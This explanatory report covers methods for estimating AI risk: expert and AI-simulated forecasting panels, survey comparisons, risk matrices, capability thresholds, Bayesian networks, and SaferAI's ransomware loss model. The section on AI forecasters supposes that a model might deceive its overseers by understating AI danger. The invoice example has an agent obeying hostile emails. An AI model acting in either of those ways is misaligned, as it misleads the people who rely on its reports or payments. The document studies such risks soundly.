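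Choosing forecasters by their accuracy may make little difference to the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to forecast the results of the Active Site laboratory trial and the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3% for the whole group and 0.18% for the 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately. This difference is small compared with the disagreement within the group, where the middle half of answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

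### Nine experts on ransomware

SaferAI used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of ransomware attacks on small businesses. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Estimating ten terms at five levels of AI capability would have required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so SaferAI left out any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI. It gave the experts equal weight.

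Murray and colleagues tested whether the experts' stated uncertainty was reasonable. An expert who disagrees with eight colleagues looking at the same evidence has a reason to be less sure, so experts should give wider ranges when their estimates are further from the group's mean. The correlation between range width and distance from the mean varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the experts, with a mean of 0.38. For at least one expert, the two were almost unrelated. An analyst who gave more weight to narrow ranges would therefore risk favoring overconfident experts. But the correlation does not measure accuracy, because a confident dissenter could be right.

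The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas a quantity has no upper limit. Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert estimated a third as many attackers with AI as without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. An analyst should ask the experts about such answers before averaging them.

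### AI models in place of experts

Human panels are slow and expensive, and Jackson and colleagues report that people who know both a field such as cybersecurity and the current state of AI are especially rare. SaferAI therefore also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the questions as five invented experts, including a defence specialist and a malware analyst. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%.

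Errors in the quantities can be serious because the model multiplies the quantities together. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were all 70% too low, the expected loss would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of its correct value. Nobody knows the correct values, so the human experts' estimates may have been too high. Either way, the choice between human and simulated experts could change SaferAI's estimate of the added risk more than tenfold.

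Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 and found that one disagreement came from the wording of a question. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Running a questionnaire past an AI model is therefore a cheap way to find ambiguous questions before they reach a human panel.

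Five personas are not equivalent to five experts. In the first round, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas had read a summary of one another's answers, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points and the difference between models hardly changed. Agreement among personas is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and an analyst will learn more from using several models.

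The simulated panels did well where Lorenz and Fritz could check the answers. The panels predicted how often AI agents would succeed on three hacking benchmarks, and the two leading models had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average. However, the models had the scores of similar agents to work from, and no comparable data exist for the number of criminals who will take up AI. The models' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, so they were too narrow to use as 90% ranges.

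Human panels disagree too. In an earlier SaferAI study, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with AI, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's answers were within 5 points of one panel's. An analyst who had used only that panel might have taken the agreement as confirmation, even though the other panel estimated a lower risk.

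### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the estimate under several assumptions about AI.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
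|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

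This makes the 0.3% hard to use. Each expert's overall risk estimate must be an average of their estimates with and without the capability, weighted by how likely they think each case is. An expert who puts the risk at 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% overall can give the capability at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The group's medians need not follow this rule exactly, but the low baseline seems to have depended on the belief that the capability was still years away.

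The experts may also have been wrong about how much the capability matters, so we can't conclude that the risk is now 1.5%. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed people about the Active Site trial, the median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core laboratory tasks, but 5.2% did. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 16%, while virologists predicted 40%. The groups were small, so this is only modest evidence that forecasting skill is more useful than knowledge of the subject.

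One group of experts expected AI to pass a written test later than it did, and another overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. The first error lowers the risk estimate and the second raises it, so correcting only the first would make the estimate too high. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

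An analyst can reduce the effect of a wrong forecast about AI's progress by asking a panel for the probability of harm at each level of capability, as this study did. When a new model reaches one of those levels, the analyst can use the corresponding figure without recruiting another panel, but should revise it given any new evidence about how much the capability affects the risk.

### Why one panel said 0.3% and another said 10%

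Two large groups of experts have given very different estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who make forecasts every month. In May and June 2026, the panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The 272 experts surveyed gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

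| | Forecasting panel | MIT survey |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe | More than 10% of the world's population dies | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy or privacy |
| What each probability covers | All AI-related catastrophes | One of 24 kinds of risk |
| Assumption about safeguards | None stated | No additional measures against AI risk |
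| Who answered | A standing panel of AI experts | AI risk specialists, each rating only their own areas |
| How they answered | Gave the probability of the event | Divided 100 points among five levels of severity |
| Reported figure | Median | Mean |

The definitions alone could account for most of the difference. Ten per cent of the world's population is about 800 million people, so the panel's death threshold is roughly 800 times the survey's, and the panel's question has no financial threshold. The panel also answered a question about a much smaller harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The panel gave about a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives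 about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

Given these answers, the panel's probability for a catastrophe with a million deaths or $100 billion in losses should lie between 0.3% and 16%. Such an event is at least as likely as one that kills 800 million people, and no more likely than one that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The two groups hardly disagree about a typical risk in the survey if the panel's probability is near the top of this range, but most of the gap has some other cause if it is near the bottom.

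Even the top of the range, 16%, is lower than the 21.5% that the survey's experts gave to dangerous capabilities alone, although the 16% covers every kind of AI risk. The experts' total for all 24 risks would be at least 21.5%. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this combined chance and expect catastrophes to be correlated. Some of the remaining gap may come from harms to democracy and privacy, which the panel's question did not cover.

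The $100 billion threshold is also lower than it sounds. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. If a respondent added up losses over the five years, a risk that costs $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion. News coverage can easily leave out the financial threshold. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened by putting the odds at one in five that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". The opening did not mention that a financial loss would be enough.

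The wording of the questions probably matters too, because people who divide 100 points among five levels may feel that each level deserves a few, which would raise the figures for very unlikely outcomes. Even with "pragmatic" safeguards, the experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Reporting the mean also gives more influence to a few very worried respondents. In the theft example, the mean was three times the median. Assuming pragmatic safeguards has a smaller effect, lowering the figure for dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%.

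The choice of experts could by itself explain a large gap between estimates. Saeri and colleagues recognise that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, especially about their own specialties. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the organisers deliberately recruited 22 people who disagreed. The worried group, all experts on the subject, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. But experts and superforecasters don't always disagree so widely. Experts gave a median 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%.

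Nobody can separate these effects with the published figures, because the two studies differ in too many ways. A direct test would give both definitions to the same people and randomly vary whether they state a probability or divide up points. Until someone runs that test, averaging 0.3% and 10% makes little sense. A decision-maker should use the study whose definition is closer to the harm in question. An insurer worried about $100 billion in losses, for instance, would learn very little from the 0.3%.

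Some critics would use neither figure. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that people trust probabilities because most come from a grounded method, but that forecasts of AI-caused extinction do not. The difference between 20% and 0.12% supports this view for extinction. The objection is much weaker for narrow questions where experts have records to work from, such as how often a fraudulent email succeeds.

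### AI models that forecast AI risk

On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of catastrophic risks on which AI models make all the forecasts. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week, reads sources and gives probabilities with short reasons. The dashboard reports the median of four models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the first results with the human panel's answers to similar questions.

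| Catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | Human experts | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

The main advantage of forecasting models is that they can answer hundreds of questions and update their answers every week. They can also estimate how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model's forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high on the assumption that AI would improve faster over the next six months than the model had predicted.

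An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026, which is the best evidence for trusting these forecasts. But a benchmark can only score questions whose answers become known, and nobody will know soon whether 6% was a good forecast for 2050. The four models' forecasts for 2050 also differed widely, with Opus 5 at 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 7.5%.

Another worry is that the models are judging systems like themselves. A model might play down the danger from AI because its developer trained it to sound reassuring, or because it is working against its overseers and trying to make them less cautious. The first results show no sign of this. The models are more pessimistic than the human experts about AI, and the two groups nearly agree about other dangers. Subtracting the median for AI-caused catastrophes from the median for all catastrophes, which is only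 a rough calculation, gives a probability of other catastrophes by 2050 of about 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts.

That is reassuring about these four models but not about later ones. A deceptive model would have the strongest incentive to hide a danger when the danger was real, so a low forecast from an AI model is weaker evidence than a high one. Taking the median of the four forecasts offers limited protection, because OpenAI and Anthropic each made two of the models. The median is the average of the middle two forecasts, so a bias shared by one company's models would affect it.

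The models may also share mistakes without any motive to mislead, because they were trained on much of the same text and can find the human panel's forecasts when they search the web. The similarity between 0.47% and 0.3% therefore does not independently confirm either figure. An analyst could test for the influence of published forecasts by blocking the models' access to them. To test for favouritism, the analyst could ask each model about the same incident twice, naming its own developer in one version and a competitor in the other.

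## Combining the factors into one estimate

The evidence for an estimate comes in different units. A capability test gives a score, red-teaming gives a break rate or a price, access records give a number of users, and experts give probabilities. An analyst can combine them by adding up scores, placing the risk in a matrix, setting a capability threshold, multiplying the steps of a scenario, or linking the factors in a Bayesian network.

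### What existing frameworks count

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the Commission must consider when it decides whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. The European Commission's Safety & Security Chapter has a longer list, with 37 possible sources of systemic risk. AI companies' own frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds. Jackson, Raman and colleagues compared those thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) and sketched an alternative, a network for estimating the risk from phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into opening a file or giving away a password).

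| | Annex XIII | EU Code | Company cyber thresholds | Berkeley phishing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Size, computing used in training, types of input and output, benchmarks, autonomy | 14 capabilities, such as hacking and evading oversight | What the model can do, such as automating a whole attack | How well the AI writes, how credible the message is |
| Training data | Quality or size of the data set | Not in the list | Not counted | Not counted |
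| Robustness | Not in the list | Lack of reliable performance | Not counted | Not counted |
| Vulnerability to attack | Not in the list | Removal of safeguards, theft of the model | Covered by the safeguards that a threshold triggers | The target's email filters and detection rate |
| Access | Business users, end users, tools | Release strategy, number of users, tools | Sometimes the attacker's skill or budget | Type of attacker |
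| Weights stated? | No | No | No, a single cut-off decides | No, but probabilities on each link would replace them |

In this section, a weight is a number for how much a factor counts, not a model's internal parameter. Under *Recital 111*, the European Commission makes an "overall assessment" of the criteria in Annex XIII. That is reasonable for a legal classification, which only determines which duties apply, but two assessors could agree on every fact about a model and still reach different results.

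The same factor can also count in opposite directions. Annex XIII treats a better data set as a sign of a more capable model and so as a reason for stricter rules, but better data usually lower the risk of accidents.

The Code asks companies to judge the overall systemic risk as well as each separate risk, but it does not prescribe a way of combining them.

### Multiplying the steps

An invented example shows how the factors can fit together. The harm is at least one wrong payment of more than €10,000 by one company's invoice agent in a year. Fraudsters send the agent an average of 50 hostile emails a year, the agent obeys 4% of them, and human review misses 10% of the resulting payments. The expected number of bad payments is:

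50 × 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.2 a year

If the emails arrive and succeed independently, the chance of at least one bad payment is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%, where e is about 2.718. This formula gives almost the same result as the earlier one for n uses, but it allows the number of attacks to vary from year to year.

Each of the five factors enters the calculation at a particular point. The last column gives the yearly chance of harm if only that factor changes.

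| Factor | Where it enters | Example of a change | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether the agent can complete a payment once fooled (100% above) | It completes only half of them | 9.5% |
| Training data | The 4%, an average of 12% for ten emails in a language rare in the data and 2% for the other 40 | Half of the emails are in the rare language | 30% |
| Robustness | A second route, mistakes on genuine invoices, which the 18% leaves out | The agent makes a serious mistake on one large invoice a year, and review misses 10% of such mistakes | 26% |
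| Vulnerability to attack | The 4% | The agent obeys 0.5%, or 10% | 2.5%, or 39% |
| Access | The 50 emails | Fraudsters send 100 | 33% |

Human review matters as much as any of the five factors, though it is not one of them. Halving the share of bad payments that reviewers miss has the same effect as halving the number of attacks.

### Why fixed weights fail

A simpler method is to score each factor out of 10, multiply each score by a fixed weight and add up the results. Suppose a company gives equal weight to attacks, the agent's obedience and the weakness of human review, and scores each one 8. It then closes the agent's public address, so hostile emails can't reach it. The score for attacks falls to zero, but the average is still 5.3, which looks like a medium risk. Multiplying the probabilities of the factors would correctly give zero, because harm by this route requires an attack.

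The same problem arises in less extreme cases. Halving the rate at which the agent obeys hostile emails prevents 0.1 bad payments a year at a company whose reviewers miss 10% of such payments, but 0.5 at a company whose reviewers miss half. The agent's vulnerability should therefore get five times as much weight at the second company. No fixed weight can be right for both, because the importance of each factor depends on the size of the others.

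Scores for the steps of a single chain can be added only if each extra point always represents the same multiplication, such as a doubling, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Few scoring schemes define their points this way. Even then, the method fails for separate routes to the same harm, such as fraud and honest mistakes. For these, an analyst must add the expected number of harms from each route, not the logarithms of those numbers.

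The choice of weights is also a matter of opinion, as Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, argue that a summary score should depend on how people will use the system. For example, fairness to different groups of people is irrelevant for a model that predicts manufacturing defects, and hostile inputs matter less for a model behind a company's firewall. But if assessors change the weights for each use, they can no longer compare the scores of two systems. Piorkowski and colleagues leave this problem open. A multiplied chain avoids it for a given harm, because every system's result is in the same unit, such as bad payments per year.

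Weighted scores are better suited to grading documents, which doesn't require estimating a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, with totals ranging from 8% to 34%. These totals measure how much the companies had committed to on paper, so a score of 34% is not evidence of any particular level of risk.

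### Risk matrices

A risk matrix assigns a rating to each combination of likelihood and severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that these ratings can be badly misleading. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. They can also give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

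In a matrix with two levels on each side, a risk might count as "likely" if its yearly chance is at least 10%, and "major" if the loss is at least €1 million. A risk gets a low rating if it is neither, a medium rating if it is only one, and a high rating if it is both.

| Invented risk | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large payment to a fraudster | 9% | €900,000 | €81,000 | Low |
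| Fines for late payment | 40% | €100,000 | €40,000 | Medium |
| Leak of customers' bank details | 1% | €4 million | €40,000 | Medium |

The matrix ranks the risk with the largest expected loss last. A company would do better on average by choosing at random which of these risks to tackle first. Cox found that matrices can be "worse than useless" when the more frequent risks are the less severe ones, as they are here. This pattern is common because organisations tend to have already dealt with risks that are both frequent and disastrous.

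More levels would reduce these errors but not remove them, since two almost identical risks can always fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the conditions under which a matrix's ranking agrees with the numerical ranking.

Cox also objected that the inputs are subjective. If a failure could cost anything from €10,000 to €10 million, nobody can objectively call it minor or major, so two assessors may give it opposite ratings.

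Defenders of matrices mostly accept the mathematics. Talbot (2018) argues that matrices encourage useful discussion, keep workshops focused and present complicated information clearly, though they can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced or biased. In a later reply, Talbot objects that critics judge the matrix separately from the inputs people give it, so their results do not reflect how it performs in practice.

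That is a fair defence of using matrices to run a meeting, but better inputs would not correct the ranking in the table above, where every input is already exact. Cox recommended using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and calls for fully quantitative assessment, with ranges of values and probability distributions. A sensible compromise is to use a matrix to decide which risks need a proper estimate, and to keep the numerical values for any risk close to a cell boundary. Anyone who can justify placing a risk in a numerically defined cell already has rough figures for its probability and severity and can multiply them.

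### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and requires safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm and requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

A threshold lets a company act quickly when it is unsure. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model Astra. It concluded this after a few days of internal tests and consultation with experts, whereas a panel study of the probability of harm could have taken months.

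The weakness of a threshold is that it turns a gradual change into a sudden one. Two models might give attackers almost the same help. The first is just above the threshold. With its help, 20% of attacks would succeed, but its safeguards block 99% of attempts to get that help, so only 0.2% of attempts lead to a successful attack. The second is just below the threshold and has no special safeguards, so 18% of attempts lead to one. Per attempt, the model that the company classed as less dangerous is 90 times as likely to contribute to a successful attack. The difference in total risk would be even larger if the second model had more users.

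Jackson and colleagues criticise companies for using such yes-or-no cut-offs and for vague terms such as "meaningful" or "significant" help. Some thresholds are numerical. The AI company Magic set one at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework used a more than twofold time saving on key hacking tasks, but OpenAI later removed this measure. Both figures describe how much a system helps an attacker rather than the chance of harm.

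A company would have to state how much risk it accepts, and then show that the required safeguards keep the risk below that level, to know what a threshold achieves. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies, and all of them scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept.

Thresholds also become less informative as models pass them, because the scale cannot distinguish a model at the highest level from a more dangerous successor. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as models approached or reached its Critical levels.

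*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing tiers on expected harm when analysts can estimate it, on scenarios when they can't, and on capabilities only as a last resort. This order makes sense for comparing risks, but a capability threshold is still a useful warning while analysts work on the slower estimate of expected harm.

### When failures go together

The 18% estimate for the invoice agent assumes that human reviewers miss 10% of bad payments, regardless of why the agent proposed them. Reviewers will miss more if the emails that fool the agent are also the most convincing to people. For example, if one hostile email in ten is a skilled forgery and the rest are crude, the forgeries may be more likely to fool both the agent and the reviewer.

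| | Skilled forgeries | Crude forgeries | All hostile emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received in a year | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| The agent would obey | 2 | 0 | 2 (4%) |
| The reviewer would miss | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 (10%) |
| Both would fail | 1 | 0 | 1 (2%) |

Separate tests of the agent and the reviewer would still give 4% and 10%. But the reviewer now misses half the emails that fool the agent, so the expected number of bad payments is 1 a year instead of 0.2, and the chance of at least one is 63%. To detect the problem, the company has to test the reviewer on the emails the agent obeyed.

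An analyst can build such connections into the estimate with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each variable, or *node*, has a set of possible states, and arrows run from each variable to those it affects. In the example, arrows run from the quality of the forgery to the agent's response and to the reviewer's. The analyst gives each node a table with the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

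The network can also be used to reason from effects back to causes, against the direction of the arrows. Before the agent responds, an email has a 10% chance of being a skilled forgery, and the reviewer has a 10% chance of missing it. If the agent obeys the email, the chance that it is skilled rises to 100%, and the reviewer's chance of missing it rises to 50%. After a loss, a company can use the same calculation to work out the most likely causes.

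New test results can change the tables too. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that treats an expert's confidence as a number of imaginary observations. If an expert's estimate of 4% is worth 100 emails, it counts as 4 successes in 100. If the agent then obeys 28 of 400 test emails, the combined estimate is 32 in 500, or 6.4%. The yearly chance of a bad payment then rises from 18% to 27% if review still misses 10%.

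The final node in the Berkeley phishing network is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Earlier nodes include how well the AI writes, what type of attacker is using it and how well the filters work. In one experiment the paper cites, 54% of people clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system. The rate was about the same for messages by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If a filter did as well in real use, and the messages that got through were no more persuasive than the rest, people would click on about 1.5% of the AI system's messages, and an estimate that used the 54% alone would be 36 times too high.

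The network is only an illustration, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities for the nodes. They also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to sell products, and that success-or-failure nodes leave out partial successes. They add that a network becomes outdated unless someone keeps revising both its structure and its numbers.

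Large networks also require many probabilities. A node that depends on three yes-or-no variables needs 8, but one that depends on ten needs 1,024, which is more than experts will estimate carefully. For most AI systems, it is better to start with a chain of multiplied probabilities and add arrows only where one failure clearly makes another more likely.

### From ranges to a distribution

The inputs to the invoice example are uncertain. If the agent could obey anywhere from 0.5% to 10% of hostile emails, the yearly chance of a bad payment could be anywhere from 2.5% to 39%. When several terms are uncertain, combining all the lowest values and then all the highest gives an extremely wide range, although the terms are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once.

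*Monte Carlo simulation* shows how likely the values in between are. It has four steps:

1. The analyst chooses a range and a distribution for each uncertain term.
2. A computer draws one value at random for each term.
3. It calculates the yearly chance of harm from those values.
4. It repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results.

Suppose there are 25 to 100 hostile emails a year, the agent obeys 0.5% to 10% of them, and review misses 5% to 20% of the resulting payments. The analyst draws each term so that every doubling within its range is equally likely, which suits quantities whose order of magnitude is uncertain. The chance of a bad payment in a year can then be anywhere from 0.6% to 86%, but 90% of the draws fall between 2% and 45%. The median is 11% and the mean is 15%. The mean is the single figure to use because it reflects all the uncertainty in the inputs.

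The company can also use the simulation to decide what to investigate next. If it learned the exact number of attacks, say 50, the 90% range would narrow only slightly, to between 2% and 41%. Testing the agent would narrow the range more: if the company learned that the agent obeys 2.2% of hostile emails, near the middle of the range on this scale, the result would be between 4% and 25%.

These results assume that the three terms are independent. If the same skilled gangs send more emails, fool the agent more often and get past review more often, the terms will be high or low together. In the extreme case, where they always rise and fall together, the 90% range widens to between 0.8% and 78%. Treating such terms as independent makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

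Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks partly because Monte Carlo simulation typically needs historical data. But an analyst can also run a simulation by sampling from ranges that experts provide, and a Bayesian network built without data relies on the same experts. The two methods work well together. The network describes how the terms depend on one another, and the simulation carries the uncertainty about each term through to the result.

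### The charge of false precision

Critics object, with some justification, that such calculations turn guesses into figures that look like measurements. Giving the invoice agent's risk as 18.1% implies knowledge that nobody has, and a range in the small print may not correct that impression. Piorkowski and colleagues give the example of election polls, where journalists report that one candidate is ahead even when the difference is within the margin of error.

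A distribution can also be falsely precise. In the simulation, the mean estimate is 15% if the analyst treats each doubling of the agent's obedience rate between 0.5% and 10% as equally likely, but 24% if the analyst draws the rate evenly from that range. Both choices fit a rate "somewhere between 0.5% and 10%", so an analyst should try both and report the difference.

Replacing the numbers with a word such as "moderate" would make the estimate harder to correct and would not make anyone better informed. With the numbers, someone who thinks the reviewer misses 30% of bad payments rather than 10% can redo the calculation and get 45%.

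A rough estimate can also be precise enough for a decision. In the original simulation, the yearly chance of a bad payment was above 1% in more than 99% of the draws. If the company's limit is 1%, it needs a better safeguard whether the estimate is 15% or 24%. If the limit is 20%, about 27% of the draws exceed it, so the company should get better evidence before it decides.

The objection is strongest when there is little basis for even a range. Caputo and colleagues think some estimates have unacceptably wide margins of error, and they give the severity of losing control of an AI system as an example of something hard to quantify. For such risks, they recommend describing a set of representative scenarios and setting tiers by the extent to which each has occurred. An analyst can still quantify the testable parts of those scenarios, such as how often a model breaks out of a sandbox, without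 multiplying the results by a guess about everything that follows.

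## Two published estimates: cybercrime and biological attack

Two published models use this kind of multiplication to estimate yearly harm from a test result. One, by SaferAI, covers cybercrime, which happens every day. The other, by Luca Righetti, covers an unprecedented event, an epidemic started by a lone attacker.

### SaferAI's ransomware model without AI

SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime in December 2025. The most fully documented one covers ransomware attacks by groups of about ten people, who lock a company's files, steal copies and demand money. The victims are companies with 75 to 250 employees. Murray and colleagues first use industry surveys, police reports and case studies to estimate the yearly loss without AI.

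Murray and colleagues estimate the number of groups by narrowing down a larger population. They assume there are 700 criminal "affiliates", who use ransomware that others supply, and count about 200 of these as groups of the right size. Of those 200, they keep the 40% that target companies like these, then the 40% of those that both lock and steal data, then the 29% of those that get in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 groups, with a 90% range of 1 to 40.

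Three methods of estimating how many attempts each group makes a year gave 150, 350 and 400, and Murray and colleagues chose 200. The two higher estimates assume that 10% of attempts succeed technically, but the model's success rate is 6.4%. Recalculated at that rate, those estimates rise to about 550 and 625, above the top of the model's range (500), so 200 may be too low.

An attack must pass nine stages that can fail. The most likely success rates range from 50% for running malicious code to 90% for collecting the data, and their product is 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim $650,000 in recovery. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the average loss is $815,000. The yearly total is:

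10 × 200 × 0.064 × $815,000 = $104 million

Murray and colleagues give $102 million because they round the loss per attack to $0.8 million. As a check, they scale the groups' ransom income up to all affiliates and get about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024. This checks only the ransoms, not the recovery costs, which make up four fifths of the loss.

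### From benchmark scores to yearly losses

To include AI in their risk model, Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks as key risk indicators. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. AI models ranked these by difficulty, and an expert partly checked the ranking. Experts then estimated the value of each term in the risk model if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. Murray and colleagues use these estimates to convert a benchmark result into a value for each term.

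The table shows the most likely values without AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with an AI that solves every task. The late-2025 level means solving 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% of those on BountyBench. The figures with AI come from SaferAI's simulated experts, and the last two rows are plain products of the values above them.

| Term | Benchmark | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every task |
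|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | BountyBench | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | BountyBench | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting into the network | BountyBench | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | BountyBench | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | BountyBench | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | Cybench | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Locking the files | Cybench | 80% | 82% | 84% |
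| Victim pays | Cybench | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | Cybench | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | Cybench | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| Success rate, all nine stages | | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Yearly loss | | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

The other four stages stay at their values without AI. On these figures, the AI of late 2025 multiplies the yearly loss by about 2.4, and an AI that solves every task multiplies it by about 5.3. No single term more than doubles, and the rise comes from many small improvements. The higher success rate accounts for over half of the 2.4-fold increase.

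Some terms are only weakly related to the benchmark used to estimate them. Murray and colleagues concede that neither benchmark is a good guide to whether victims pay. They use Cybench for that term because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well an AI could encrypt the files.

Multiplying the most likely values leaves out the uncertainty in them, so Murray and colleagues also run a Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 draws. Each draw takes every value from the answers of one randomly chosen expert. This keeps a pessimistic expert's high estimates together, which correctly widens the final range.

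With the AI of late 2025, the most likely yearly loss in the simulation is $103 million, with a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With an AI that solves every task, it is $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $102 million baseline is a plain product, so it should be compared with the plain product for the late-2025 AI, which is $246 million. The $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, so its closeness to the baseline doesn't mean that AI adds nothing.

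These ranges describe uncertainty about the average yearly loss. Murray and colleagues say that estimating the chance of a single disastrous year would need a separate model.

### Results from all nine models

The nine models range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of them, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss, with the largest increase in phishing. An AI that solved every task raised the risk further. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped weak or strong attackers more. They also found that the number of attackers, the success rate and the damage per attack each mattered most in some models, but the number of attempts per attacker never did.

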